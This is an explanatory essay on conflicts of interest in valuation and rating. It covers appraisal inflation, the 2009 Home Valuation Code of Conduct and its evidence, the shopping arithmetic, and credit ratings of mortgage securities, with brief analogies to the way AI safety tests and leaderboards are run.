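# Separating the people who build a model from those whose pay depends on its outputs

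## How pay can bias a model's output

Banks, investors and home buyers rely on numbers they cannot easily check, such as the value of a house, the chance that a bond will default, or the most a trading desk is likely to lose in a day. One group calculates the number, and another group's pay often depends on whether it comes out high or low. After a series of scandals, financial regulators separated the two groups with barriers called firewalls or walls. AI companies now face a similar problem, because the company that hopes to sell an AI system usually also runs or pays for its safety tests.

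A model, in the broad sense, is any formal method that turns data and assumptions into an answer on which other people rely. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US agencies, limits the term to complex methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to data and produce numerical estimates. That excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. It also excludes generative AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing for the guidance to cover. The definition in a 2022 draft from the UK's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principle for banks*, is broader and allows expert judgement as an input and qualitative outputs. Under that definition, a home appraisal is a model, even though much of it rests on the appraiser's judgement, and so are a credit rating, a stock recommendation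 and a safety test of an AI system. AI companies also call their products models, but for questions of separation, the model is the test used to evaluate the product.

All of these methods depend on judgment as well as data. The Federal Reserve says that a developer's judgment influences a model's design, inputs, assumptions and methodology. Competent people can therefore reach different answers without making a mistake, and pay mostly biases a model's output by influencing which of those answers they choose.

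### Who produces the answer and who profits from it

*Competition and Appraisal Inflation*, a 2018 paper on appraisers' incentives, describes how an American home buyer got a mortgage in the mid-2000s. After agreeing on a price with the seller, the buyer sent the sales agreement to a loan officer, who might work for the lender or for an independent mortgage broker. The loan officer ordered an appraisal, typically from someone on a list of favoured appraisers, and enclosed the agreement, so the appraiser knew the price before starting work. The lender then treated the lower of the price and the appraised value as the value of the house.

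That last convention makes the incentives lopsided, which predictably led to inflated appraisals. The sale goes ahead whether the appraisal matches the agreed price or is well above it. If the appraisal is below the price, the buyer needs a larger down payment and the sale may fall through, in which case the seller, the estate agents and the loan officer all lose. The appraiser, usually an independent contractor, wants the next order. If the value is too high, the loss falls on whoever holds the loan when the borrower stops paying, often an investor who bought it later.

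The people who produce a model's output are sometimes paid by a company with a stake in that output. Under an arrangement called "issuer pays", a company that issues a bond chooses and pays the agency that rates the bond. A stock analyst may work for a bank that hopes to win business from the companies the analyst covers. The staff who calculate a bank's risk figures are paid by the bank, which must hold more capital if those figures go up.

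### The routes of pressure

A checker here means the person or body that produces or verifies the answer. The simplest way to influence a checker, and one that needs no conversation, is to choose who gets the job. *Competition and Appraisal Inflation* quotes an account that brokers in the market for riskier mortgages did not need to pressure appraisers directly, because they could keep switching until they found one who reliably gave them the values they needed. Getting several answers, or approaching several checkers, and using the most favourable is known as shopping.

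Pay can also bias a model less visibly, through the choice of assumptions. Suppose an office building earns $1 million a year after costs, and an appraiser values it by dividing that income by the return that investors require. At a required return of 5 percent, the building is worth $20 million. At 4.5 percent, it is worth $22.2 million, or 11 percent more. Both rates may be defensible, so whoever supplies the rate largely controls the valuation. Someone reviewing the work later will find a standard method and correct arithmetic with either rate.

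An override is a change that someone makes by hand to a model's output. Banks often have good reason to make one, and the Federal Reserve lists such adjustments among the ordinary responses to a model that has stopped performing as expected. But overrides can bias the results when people look for errors in only one direction. Suppose a model's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of $15,000. Staff correct every answer that is too low to its true value and leave the high ones alone. Each correction makes an answer more accurate, but the average answer ends up about $6,000 too high.

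Pay can also influence when a new version of a model goes live. Managers can press to release it before the end of the quarter if it improves the figure their pay depends on, or ask for another round of testing if it doesn't. They can usually give a respectable technical reason for either request. The Federal Reserve says that validation, a review of whether a model works, generally comes before first use, but it accepts that an urgent business need may require using the model sooner, with extra controls. The people who profit from the model are often best placed to declare such a need.

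Career incentives can also bias a checker, who may win repeat orders, a bonus or a job with the party under judgment, or lose a place on the list of checkers. *Competition and Appraisal Inflation* formally models an appraiser who weighs future business against the discomfort of reporting an untrue value. The paper defines the appraiser's tolerance level as the largest gap between the sale price and the honest value that the appraiser is willing to cover up. In the model, this tolerance rises with the number of appraisers competing for each transaction. If that is right, bringing in more checkers, a natural remedy in most markets, could make the bias worse. The paper acknowledges the opposing view that competition gives checkers a stronger reason to protect their reputations. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one market to another.

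### Shopping among honest checkers

Pay can bias a model's output even when the checkers are honest, as long as the person buying the answer can choose among several.

Suppose a house is worth exactly $300,000. Three appraisers value it independently. None of them has any bias: their estimates follow a bell curve centred on $300,000, with a standard deviation of $15,000. The owner orders all three appraisals and shows the bank the highest. For three independent draws from the same bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected value of the highest is

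μ + 3σ / (2√π), or about μ + 0.846σ,

a classic result that *A Formula for the Expected Value of the Maximum of Three Independent Normals*, a note from Purdue University's statistics department, recovers as a special case of a more general formula. Here that comes to $300,000 + 0.846 × $15,000, or about $312,700. The reason is easy to see. A single honest appraisal has an even chance of coming in below the true value, but the highest of three comes in below it only if all three do, and the chance of that is one in eight.

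More appraisals make the bias larger, though each extra one adds less. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, tabulates the expected gap between the highest and lowest of several draws from a normal distribution. Because the distribution is symmetric, the expected highest draw is half that gap above the mean.

| Honest appraisals ordered | Expected highest, in standard deviations above the mean | Average value shown to the bank |
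|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $300,000 |
| 2 | 0.564 | $308,500 |
| 3 | 0.846 | $312,700 |
| 5 | 1.163 | $317,400 |
| 10 | 1.539 | $323,100 |

A real owner would probably not order a batch. Suppose instead that the owner orders appraisals one at a time and stops at the first that reaches $310,000, the minimum the sale needs. Each appraisal has about a 25 percent chance of reaching that value, so the owner needs four on average. The one that ends up in the file averages about $319,000, even though the appraiser did honest work and never heard from the owner about the number.

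The calculation assumes that the appraisers' errors are independent. In practice, appraisers look at many of the same recent sales, so their errors tend to go in the same direction. If half of the variance in their errors is common to all three, the highest of the three appraisals averages about $309,000 instead of $312,700. Shopping around has the largest effect where checkers disagree most, which is also where an outsider has the most trouble telling that an answer is too high.

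The figures in the table would stay the same even if the owner were forbidden to speak to the appraisers, and the appraisers were paid a flat fee and not told the sale price. The bias enters after they have finished, when the owner chooses which appraisal to submit. Removing it requires either having a third party assign a single appraiser or making the owner hand over every appraisal. Therule requiring every appraisal also gives the bank a better estimate than any single appraisal would, because the average of the three is centred on $300,000 with a standard deviation of about $8,700. The bank could even use the highest appraisal alone if it knew that there had been three, since it could subtract $12,700. It is misled when it sees one report and assumes that there were no others.

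The same arithmetic applies to AI rankings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could privately test many versions of a system on a popular public leaderboard and publish only the best score.

### Kinds of separation

A separation is any rule or structure that prevents people who profit from an answer from influencing those who produce it. There are eight main kinds, and each still leaves some way to exert that influence.

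| Separation | What it means | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on contact | People who profit may not discuss the answer with the checker | The choice of checker; a checker's own guess about what the client wants |
| Pay rule | The checker's pay may not depend on the answer or on the business it brings in | Repeat orders, promotion, a later job |
| Reporting line | The checker's boss sits outside the business that profits | Pressure from senior managers over both sides |
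| Third-party selection | Someone with no stake picks the checker | Control over the data and assumptions that the checker receives |
| Third-party payment | The money comes from someone other than the party under judgment | Shopping, if that party still chooses |
| Validation | Staff who neither built the model nor earn money from it review it | Findings that the business is free to ignore |
| Look-back review | If a checker leaves to work for a party they judged, others re-examine their past judgments | Any harm done before the review |
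| Disclosure | The public learns the method, the assumptions, who paid or how many answers there were | Readers who cannot use the information, or do not try |

Regulators differ in how much weight they give to separation. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect in May 2024, makes independent validation one of its five principles. The Federal Reserve asks for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. But it also holds that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review, not on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. A well-placed reviewer who does not understand the model is of little use. Rules still tend to target structure, partly because outsiders can check an organisation chart more easily than they can judge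 rigour.

Separation also has a drawback, because the people who use a model often know things that its builders do not. The Federal Reserve encourages business managers to question methods and assumptions when results surprise them. A total ban on contact would stop a trader from pointing out a real mistake in the data, although it would also prevent the trader from pointing out only the mistakes that cost the desk money.

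### How researchers detect pressure

People who pressure a checker seldom put it in writing, so researchers look for signs of the pressure in data. *What is Forensic Finance?* (Griffin and Kruger, 2024) surveys the methods, several of which are used in quite different markets.

One way to check for bias is to compare a model's answers with what happened later. Bonds with a given rating should default about as often as the rating implied, and bank regulators ask for the same kind of comparison as part of validation. But bad luck looks like bias in this comparison. After a housing crash, nearly every earlier appraisal seems too high, including those from appraisers under no pressure. The errors are stronger evidence of bias when they are larger where somebody had more to gain.

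Researchers can avoid the wait if someone with nothing at stake has measured the same thing. Dartmouth's *Eric Zitzewitz* (2013), a profile of the economist, describes how he and his colleague Zinman compared the snowfall that ski resorts reported with figures from government weather stations. The resorts reported more snow, which might only reflect a difference in altitude between the resorts and the stations. But altitude can't explain why the gap widened at weekends, especially at resorts that cater to experts or lie within driving distance of a major city.

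Bias can also show up as what researchers call bunching around a threshold. If a loan goes through only when the appraisal reaches the sale price, pressure on appraisers should produce many appraisals at exactly that price and very few just below it. Griffin and Kruger cite work by Garmaise, who used clusters of reported assets just above round numbers to detect misreporting by mortgage borrowers.

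The shape of the pattern is some evidence of how it arose. If an owner shopped around for honest appraisals, there would be a gap below the threshold, because the low ones never reach the file, but no spike exactly at it. A spike suggests that somebody adjusted the answer to fit, but it isn't proof. A price that a buyer and seller freely agreed on is real evidence of what a house is worth, so an appraiser who knows the price may drift towards it in good faith.

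Researchers most often use difference-in-differences to judge whether a new rule worked. They compare the change in a group the rule covers with the change in a similar group it doesn't cover. Suppose appraisals on covered loans ran 6 percent too high before the rule and 3 percent too high after, while appraisals on other loans went from 5 percent too high to 4 percent. The covered group improved by 3 percentage points, but 1 of those points would probably have come without the rule, as it did for the other loans, so the rule's estimated effect is 2 points.

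The estimate is valid only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the rule. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers usually check whether the groups moved together in the years before the rule. The method can also mislead when a rule pushes business from one group to the other. If the lenders who most want high values shift to loans outside the rule, the covered group looks better and the comparison group looks worse. Both changes inflate the estimated benefit of the rule.

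Griffin and Kruger describe a trade-off in all such work between proving that misconduct exists and measuring its extent. A researcher who counts only appraisals that match the sale price to the dollar finds a pattern that is hard to explain away, but misses appraisers who added another $500 to disguise the match. A broader measure, such as the average gap between appraisals and later sale prices, captures those appraisers but also includes a lot of honest error. Griffin and Kruger also warn that journals may favour shocking findings, so studies that looked for pressure and found none are probably underrepresented in print.

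## Home appraisals after the 2009 conduct code

In May 2009 a code of conduct separated loan staff from appraisers on some American mortgages but not on others, so researchers could test the effect of separation by comparing the two groups. They found that the code made appraisals somewhat less inflated, but most of the bias remained.

### Why a low value can kill a sale

Lenders set the size and price of a mortgage largely by the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan divided by the value of the house. Federal bank rules require lenders to use the lower of the contract price and the appraisal as the value, and so do Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy a large share of American mortgages.

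Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $300,000, has $60,000 in cash and wants to borrow the other $240,000, or 80 percent. If the appraisal is $320,000, nothing changes. If it is $285,000, 80 percent is only $228,000, and the buyer has to find another $12,000. Otherwise the seller must cut the price, or the buyer must pay for mortgage insurance or a higher interest rate. Standard sales contracts also let the buyer withdraw when the appraisal is below the price.

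Calem, Lambie-Hanson and Nakamura (2015), in *Information Losses in Home Purchase Appraisals*, blame much of the resulting bias on the rule that lenders use the lower of the price and the appraisal. If both are honest but imprecise estimates, the lower one will on average be too low. With independent errors of 5 percent each, it is about 2.8 percent too low, just as an owner who shows the bank the higher of two such appraisals overstates the value by the same amount on average. An appraiser who nudges a low value upward partly corrects the error caused by the rule.

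Their model shows how far such an appraiser would go. Let *p* be the contract price, *a* the honest value and *r* the value the appraiser reports. A report below the price costs the lender *b*(*p* − *r*) in lost business, and an inflated one costs it *d*(*r* − *a*)² in extra defaults. Minimising the sum gives

*r* = *a* + *b*/(2*d*), but never more than *p*.

If *b*/(2*d*) is $10,000, the appraiser of the $300,000 house raises an honest value of $293,000 to $300,000, and one of $280,000 to $290,000. The appraiser leaves honest values above the price unchanged. The model therefore predicts many appraisals at the contract price and few below it. In national data from 2007 to mid-2012, about half of appraisals were at the price or within 1 percent above it, and fewer than a tenth were below it.

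The appraiser in this model cares about the lender's losses from default. A lender that plans to sell the loan has less reason to care about those losses, which makes *d* smaller and the inflation larger.

### From one lawsuit to a national code

In April 2006 eAppraiseIT began supplying appraisals to Washington Mutual, the country's largest savings and loan. eAppraiseIT was an appraisal management company, which takes a lender's order, picks an appraiser and delivers the report. According to the New York Attorney General's *NY Attorney General Sues First American And Its Subsidiary* (2007), Washington Mutual complained within weeks that the values were too low. It pressed eAppraiseIT to use only a bank-chosen panel of "Proven Appraisers", whose places depended on how many of their appraisals came in "on value". In February 2007 eAppraiseIT's president told executives at its parent company,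 First American, that "we have agreed to roll over and just do it". Two months later he wrote that the company regarded the arrangement as a violation of federal rules. eAppraiseIT supplied the bank with about 262,000 appraisals in all.

Washington Mutual replied that inflated appraisals were against its interests, the Los Angeles Times' *Suit alleges appraisal firm hiked values* reported. But the bank sold many of its loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which makes this defence weaker than it would be for a bank that kept its loans. The attorney general's office said federal law barred it from suing the bank, so it sued eAppraiseIT and First American instead. The two companies settled in 2012 for $4 million in penalties and $3.8 million in costs, according to HousingWire's *New York AG settles WaMu appraisal case*.

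The investigation's more important result was a March 2008 agreement in which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac promised the attorney general to buy only loans whose appraisals met a new code. American Banker's *Fannie Mae Reaches Agreement with New York Attorney General* reported that Fannie Mae also promised $12 million over five years for an institute to monitor home valuation and take complaints, and that the attorney general ended his inquiry into the company. The code was a private agreement, and the main federal bank regulators opposed it. But the two companies backed about 69 percent of new mortgages in 2009, so few lenders could ignore their terms.

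The March 2008 version of the *Home Valuation Code of Conduct* was stricter than the final one. It barred lenders from basing new mortgages on appraisals by their own employees or by a management company in which they held more than 20 percent. It also banned all communication between loan staff and appraisers. After a comment period, the final version allowed in-house appraisers and lender-owned management companies under certain conditions, and banned only "substantive" communication that could affect the value. It took effect on 1 May 2009.

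The Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's main response to the financial crisis, ended the code in July 2010 but wrote several of its provisions into law. The Federal Reserve's rule under the act took effect in April 2011, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *The Federal Reserve Board's Interim Final Rule on Valuation Independence*. The rule applies to any consumer loan secured by the borrower's main home, regardless of who ends up owning the loan. That closed a gap in coverage but also removed the comparison group that researchers had used to judge the code.

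### Who may order an appraisal

FHFA's *Home Valuation Code of Conduct* (2008), the final code from the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, made the lender, or a third party it authorised, responsible for choosing and paying the appraiser. Mortgage brokers and estate agents could no longer do either. Within the lender, the code barred loan production staff, anyone who earned a commission on completed loans, and anyone who ultimately reported to an officer on the production side from choosing or recommending an appraiser, or helping decide who was on the approved list.

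Nobody acting for the lender could tell an appraiser the value they hoped for or the loan amount, ask for an estimate before placing the order, or tie payment or future work to the appraised value. The lender could still ask for an explanation or point out a factual error. An in-house appraiser had to report to someone outside sales and loan production, and the appraiser's pay could not depend on the value or on whether the loan closed.

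The code also restricted lenders from shopping for a higher appraisal. A lender could order a second appraisal only if it had reason to think the first was flawed and recorded why, or if a review policy written in advance called for one. Under such a policy, it had to use the most reliable appraisal, not the highest. Lenders also had to check a random sample of their valuations, normally 10 percent, and report any problems to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac.

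The Dodd-Frank rules, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Valuation independence* (2016), keep most of these barriers and add a penalty. A lender that learns of improper pressure or a conflict of interest before closing may not make a loan based on the valuation, unless it documents that it took reasonable care to establish that the value was not materially wrong. Lenders must also pay independent appraisers a "customary and reasonable" fee for the area. Lenders with assets of $250 million or less may find it hard to staff separate chains of command, so they can instead keep any employee who orders, performs or reviews a valuation out of the decision on that loan.

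The 2009 code made one large exception to its ban on target values. Lenders could still give the appraiser a copy of the sales contract, which states the price.

### Appraisal management companies

Many lenders met the new requirements by hiring appraisal management companies, which was an easy way to show compliance. The code also allowed a lender's own independent staff to order appraisals, although Calem and colleagues write that it compelled lenders to use these companies.

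*The Impact of the Home Valuation Code of Conduct* (Ding and Nakamura, 2015) reports that appraisal management companies' share of appraisals in one national database rose from about 4.5 percent in the second quarter of 2009 to 47.6 percent at the end of 2011. It also cites industry estimates of 15 to 50 percent before the code and 60 to 80 percent in 2011. The two sets of figures differ on the starting share, but both put the companies' share at around half of the market or more by the end of 2011.

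In principle, a management company protects appraisers because it serves many lenders, so no appraiser depends on any single lender. But the company still has to keep those lenders as clients. eAppraiseIT, a management company, gave in to Washington Mutual because it wanted more of the bank's business.

### What changed after May 2009

Ding and Nakamura had data on appraisals whether or not a loan followed. Earlier studies mostly used data from completed loans, so they missed many of the low appraisals that had stopped a sale.

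They compared homes likely to fall under the code with more expensive ones, whose buyers often needed loans too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. They looked at the six months on either side of the change, leaving out April and May 2009, when lenders were adjusting. The table shows the distribution of appraisals without controls for other factors.

| Appraised value | Covered homes, before and after | Comparison homes, before and after | Difference between the changes |
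|---|---|---|---|
| Below the contract price | 11.0%, 15.2% | 11.4%, 14.2% | +1.5 points |
| Exactly at the price | 34.7%, 36.1% | 38.0%, 39.9% | −0.5 points |
| Up to 5% above | 40.7%, 39.4% | 34.9%, 34.0% | −0.4 points |
| More than 5% above | 13.6%, 9.3% | 15.7%, 11.9% | −0.6 points |

Very high appraisals became much rarer, but the decline was almost as fast among the comparison homes, so the housing crash probably explains most of it. The share of appraisals exactly at the contract price rose slightly in both groups.

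Ding and Nakamura estimate that the code raised the share of low appraisals by 2.1 percentage points over six months, controlling for lender, metropolitan area and neighbourhood. The effect was 3.0 points over the first three months and 1.9 over a year. The code also reduced the share of appraisals at least 5 percent above the price by 1.2 points, but that result is only weakly significant. They conclude that appraised values remained inflated on average.

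The true effect was probably larger. Ding and Nakamura knew only rounded prices, not loan amounts, and fewer than a quarter of mortgage buyers in the expensive comparison group took out loans too large for the code to cover. Most of the comparison homes may therefore also have been subject to the code. When they limited the comparison group to even more expensive homes, the estimated rise in low appraisals grew to 3.3 points.

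The code also raised the share of covered applications that lenders rejected for insufficient collateral. The increase was about 1.2 percentage points over six months, from a base of 3.2 percent, and 0.5 points over a year. The effect on low appraisals was concentrated in Arizona, California, Florida and Nevada, where the crash was worst.

An unbiased appraiser should come in below the contract price about as often as above it. One who sensibly gives that price some weight will land closer to it, but still on both sides. So 15 percent of appraisals below the price is still far too few, and the extra low appraisals were not necessarily mistakes. Some may have been wrong, though, since appraisers in a falling market had few normal sales to work from and many foreclosures.

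Refinancing shows pressure from lenders more clearly, because there is no buyer, seller or contract price. Shi and Zhang (2015), in *Appraisal inflation*, compared refinance loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which the code covered, with other refinance loans. They estimated each house's value by adjusting its earlier purchase price for the change in local house values, then measured how far the 2009 appraisal exceeded that estimate. This excess fell more for the covered loans, and covered loans made after May 2009 defaulted less often. The lower default rate is weaker evidence, since lenders were also tightening their other standards.

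*Competition and Appraisal Inflation* cites work by Agarwal, Ambrose and Yao, who estimate that refinancing bias fell by up to 45 percent after the code. Ding and Nakamura estimate a much smaller effect for purchases. The studies measure different things, but the contrast is what one would expect if the code reduced pressure from loan staff but did not change the influence of the contract price.

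### Repeat business and competition

In *Relational Contracts, Reputational Concerns, and Appraiser Behavior*, Agarwal, Song and Yao (2017) examined 3.66 million appraisals by about 52,500 appraisers between 2012 and 2015, after the reforms. About 42 percent were at or near the contract price and 7.5 percent were below it. The share below the price is half what Ding and Nakamura found in late 2009. However, house prices were recovering by 2012–2015 and the data come from a different source, so the difference doesn't show that the code lost its effect.

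They then tracked how much work each lender gave an appraiser after a low appraisal. Each additional appraisal below the price in a month was associated with 3.7 percent less business from that lender afterwards. Lenders also seemed to dislike extremely inflated appraisals, since an appraisal more than 15 percent above the price was associated with 5.6 percent fewer orders than a lower one. Appraisers who did most of their work for a single lender delivered 25.5 percent more appraisals at the price to that lender than other appraisers did, and 18.9 percent fewer to their remaining clients. Skill and the local market do not easily explain that pattern, because the same appraisers behaved differently depending on the client.

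Under the Dodd-Frank rules, a lender may not drop an appraiser for failing to reach a set value. A lender that instead sends the appraiser fewer orders leaves little evidence of why. The 2009 code had required written reasons for removing an appraiser from an approved list, but not for giving a listed appraiser less work.

Another researcher, Tzioumis, found no link between inflated appraisals and later business. *Competition and Appraisal Inflation* plausibly attributes the disagreement to his data, which included very few appraisals below the price. He was in effect comparing the later business of appraisers who went well above the price with that of appraisers who matched it, a difference that does not matter to the sale.

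Management companies weakened these ties only slightly. Agarwal and colleagues found that appraisals ordered through a management company were 1.1 percent less likely to match the price and 0.7 percent less likely to exceed it. Companies that did most of their business with one lender were 1.8 percent more likely to match the price for that lender than for their other clients, although the estimate is imprecise. Calem and colleagues also found that appraisals matched the price less often when a management company was involved.

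More appraisers competing for the same work could make the problem worse, as the theory in *Competition and Appraisal Inflation* predicts. The paper tests this on home purchase loans made between 2003 and 2006 by New Century, a large lender to riskier borrowers. In that sample, 47 percent of appraisals exactly matched the purchase price and only 2 percent were below it. The share matching the price was 3.7 percentage points higher in metropolitan areas where the number of appraisers per transaction was one standard deviation higher. The difference was 1.6 points when competition was measured by how concentrated the local appraisal market was. The effect was strongest where house prices had risen fastest, and it faded in 2006.

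Those loans predate the code, but Agarwal and colleagues also found that, after it took effect, appraisals matched the sale price more often in competitive markets. The code changed who ordered appraisals, but appraisers still had to compete for the orders.

### Misreported houses

An appraiser usually values a house by finding similar ones that sold recently and adjusting their prices for the differences. If a comparable house is smaller than the one for sale, the appraiser adds to its price. Understating the comparable house's size therefore raises the appraised value of the house for sale.

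Eriksen, Kuang and Zhu, in *Attribute (Mis)Reporting and Appraisal Bias*, looked for this in appraisals from 2013 to 2017. Since 2011, appraisers have had to report the features of comparable sales as well as those of the house they are valuing, so the same house often appears in several reports. Of 3.5 million houses, only 1.7 percent had all seven features recorded identically in every report. Much of the variation comes from rounding or differences in measurement, but a quarter of the houses had reported floor areas that differed by at least 100 square feet. At appraisers' usual adjustments, such a difference could change a valuation by about $23,100.

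Appraisers have better information about a house they have inspected than about one they know only from public records, which could explain why descriptions of the same house differ. To rule this out, Eriksen and colleagues selected about 367,000 houses that an appraiser had valued for a sale and then used as a comparable in a later report. Nearly half still had at least one feature that was described inconsistently. On average, appraisers described these houses as larger and in better condition when valuing them than when using them as comparables.

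Their most telling test compares how the same appraiser described one past sale each time they used it as a comparable for a different house. The description should not depend on which house the appraiser is valuing. Yet appraisers gave the comparable a slightly smaller floor area and a worse condition, design and view when the new house's contract price was above a computer's estimate of its value, which is when the new sale most needed a high appraisal.

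The average difference in floor area was only 4 square feet, and most repeated descriptions matched. So although the finding is strong evidence that some appraisers misreport on purpose, it doesn't mean that every appraisal contains a large distortion. Even so, among borrowers with small down payments, those whose appraisals understated a comparable house were 6 to 15 percent more likely to fall seriously behind on their payments.

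### Why the bias survived

An appraiser who knows the contract price knows what value the lender, buyer and seller would all like, without anyone having to say so. *Competition and Appraisal Inflation* describes work by Eriksen and colleagues on foreclosed homes valued between 2012 and 2015. Two appraisers valued each home, and only one knew the contract price. The appraisers who knew it chose different comparable sales and adjustments from those who didn't, and arrived at the contract price.

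Agarwal and colleagues found something similar on a larger scale. When banks ordered appraisals of distressed homes before putting them on the market, the appraised values were spread evenly on either side of the eventual contract price, with no spike at that price. Computer estimates for the homes in their main sample were spread the same way. If appraisals clustered at the contract price simply because it was right, these other valuations should have clustered there too.

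Withholding the contract from appraisers would be a simple remedy, and even mortgage brokers have supported it. In 2012 testimony to the House Financial Services Committee, they asked Congress to stop lenders from giving appraisers the sale price or the listing price. They also wanted to remove an existing barrier by letting loan originators order appraisals and discuss them with appraisers again.

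There is a reasonable case for showing appraisers the price, because it is evidence of value and may reflect a renovation that public records miss. But the lender already has the price, and if it also wants an independent opinion, it loses much of the benefit when the appraiser starts from that price. The lender could combine the two estimates itself, though the lower-of-the-two rule is an obstacle. As long as a small shortfall can stop a sale, appraisers will have a reason to round up, even if nobody contacts them.

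### Complaints about cost, delay and quality

Builders, estate agents, brokers and many appraisers attacked the code soon after it took effect. Builder's *7 Ways the New Appraisal Code Goes Wrong* collected their complaints. In a survey by the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), more than a quarter of builders reported cancelled contracts because of low appraisals. In an estate agents' association survey of appraisers, about half said their fees had fallen, 70 percent said consumers were paying more, and about 85 percent thought quality had declined. Management companies kept part of the fee, and critics said that experienced appraisers were turning the work down.

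The regulator, FHFA, rejected most of this in *Strengthening Appraiser Independence and Improving the Valuation Process* (2009). It argued that falling house prices and tighter lending standards explained the problems, and that the code had not lowered appraisals. It conceded that the code may have slowed appraisals at first.

Ding and Nakamura's results support the industry's position on low appraisals. The code produced more low appraisals and more rejected loans during a housing crash. Ding and Nakamura suggest that this may have deepened the fall in prices, but they did not measure that effect.

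The evidence on quality is harder to interpret. Low values were 2.5 to 7.4 percentage points less common when lenders ordered appraisals directly than when they used management companies. That could mean the companies hired hurried appraisers who didn't know the area, or that their appraisers felt freer to report a low value. Agarwal and colleagues found that appraisals through management companies were less likely to be extreme in either direction, which doesn't fit well with a general collapse in quality. The complaints about fees rest mainly on surveys of people whose income was at stake, and the Dodd-Frank fee rule was at least a partial response to them.

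Cost and delay are again a concern in 2026. On 2 November Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac introduced a new appraisal reporting standard, which NAHB (2026) welcomed as a step towards valuations that fully reflect new construction. The appraiser workforce was already ageing and shrinking. *Waivers, AUS are lenders' hedge against any UAD 3.6 crunch* (McNamara, 2026) reports that some lenders planned to avoid higher fees and long waits by relying more on waivers, which let a loan go ahead without a traditional appraisal.

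### The rule for automated valuations

An automated valuation model is software that estimates a home's value from data such as past sales and property records. Unlike a human appraiser, the software has no career or repeat business at stake, but the people who choose it, set it up and supply its data may profit from a high estimate. The Dodd-Frank appraisal independence rules do not cover a value that software produces on its own.

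Six federal agencies filled that gap with a separate rule in 2024. Lenders and other institutions that use these models for the transactions it covers must have policies and controls to ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). They must protect against data manipulation, seek to avoid conflicts of interest, test random samples and comply with anti-discrimination laws. The rule took effect on 1 October 2025, and in July 2026 FHFA's page for *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024) still listed it as final, with that effective date.

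The conflict-of-interest duty is much less specific than the barriers around human appraisers, and the agencies left each institution to design its own controls. The 2009 code had allowed a second automated valuation, like a second appraisal, only for a documented reason or under a policy set in advance. That limit is more important with software because a lender can run several models on the same house in seconds and keep the highest estimate.

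## Credit ratings of mortgage securities before 2008

Lenders sold many of their mortgages, and banks packaged them into securities. The investors who bought these securities never saw the houses and relied on credit ratings. The biggest rating agencies had policies meant to keep business interests out of their analysts' work, but one of them routinely gave more top ratings than its model supported, and S&P managers set commercial goals for a model update.

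### What a rating is and who pays for it

A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay, from AAA at the top (Moody's writes Aaa) down to D for default. Grades of BBB- and above are called "investment grade". *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) lists the default rates that Fitch, one of the three largest agencies, assumed for corporate bonds. Fitch expected 0.19 percent of AAA bonds and 7.26 percent of BBB- bonds to default over ten years. The ten grades from AAA to BBB- all fall within that range, so a small error in a bond's estimated default rate can move it several grades.

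Bond sellers paid the three largest agencies for most of their ratings, an arrangement called "issuer pays", according to *Reforming Credit Rating Agencies* (Gallagher, 2009), testimony for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator.

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes how the bank arranging a complex security had a lot of influence over the rating process. The prospectus typically made a minimum rating a condition of the sale. The agencies gave away their rating software, so the bank often knew the likely result before it asked for a rating, when it could still change the structure of the deal. The bank and the agency might then negotiate the assumptions. If they could not agree, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency.

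Coval and colleagues report that Moody's earned 44 percent of its 2006 revenue from rating such securities and 32 percent from rating ordinary corporate bonds. Roughly 60 percent of the securities worldwide had a AAA rating, compared with less than 1 percent of corporate issues. Banks also wanted to hold AAA securities themselves, because regulators required only half as much capital against them as against other investment-grade securities.

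### How assumptions set the size of the AAA layer

A bank can turn risky loans into safer securities by pooling the loans and selling claims on the pool that are repaid in order of priority. Coval and colleagues illustrate this with two $1 bonds, each with a 10 percent chance of defaulting and paying nothing. The junior claim on the pool absorbs the first $1 of losses, and the senior claim absorbs the second, so the senior claim fails only if both bonds default. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim has a 1 percent chance of failing and the junior claim has a 19 percent chance. But if the bonds always default together, the senior claim has a 10 percent chance of failing, the same as each bond.

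The same logic determines how much of a large pool can be AAA. Suppose a pool holds 100 mortgages of equal size, each with a 5 percent chance of defaulting over five years, and each default loses half the loan. The AAA layer may have at most a 0.1 percent chance of any loss, which is about what Fitch's figures imply over five years. If defaults are independent, the chance of more than 12 defaults is 0.15 percent, and the chance of more than 13 is 0.05 percent. The lower layers therefore have to absorb the losses from 13 defaults, which equal 6.5 percent of the pool, and the other 93.5 percent can be AAA.

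Suppose there is a one in ten chance of a housing slump, and each mortgage has a 23 percent chance of default in a slump and a 3 percent chance otherwise. The average is still 5 percent, but defaults now tend to happen together. The AAA layer has to withstand 33 defaults, so it shrinks to 83.5 percent of the pool. The table also shows what happens if every default rate doubles.

| Average default rate | AAA share if defaults are independent | AAA share with a one in ten chance of a slump |
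|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.5% | 83.5% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 71.0% |

In this example, assuming the slump won't happen adds more to the AAA layer than halving the default rate does. On a $1 billion pool with a 5 percent default rate, that assumption moves $100 million of debt from lower ratings to AAA, although the mortgages are the same.

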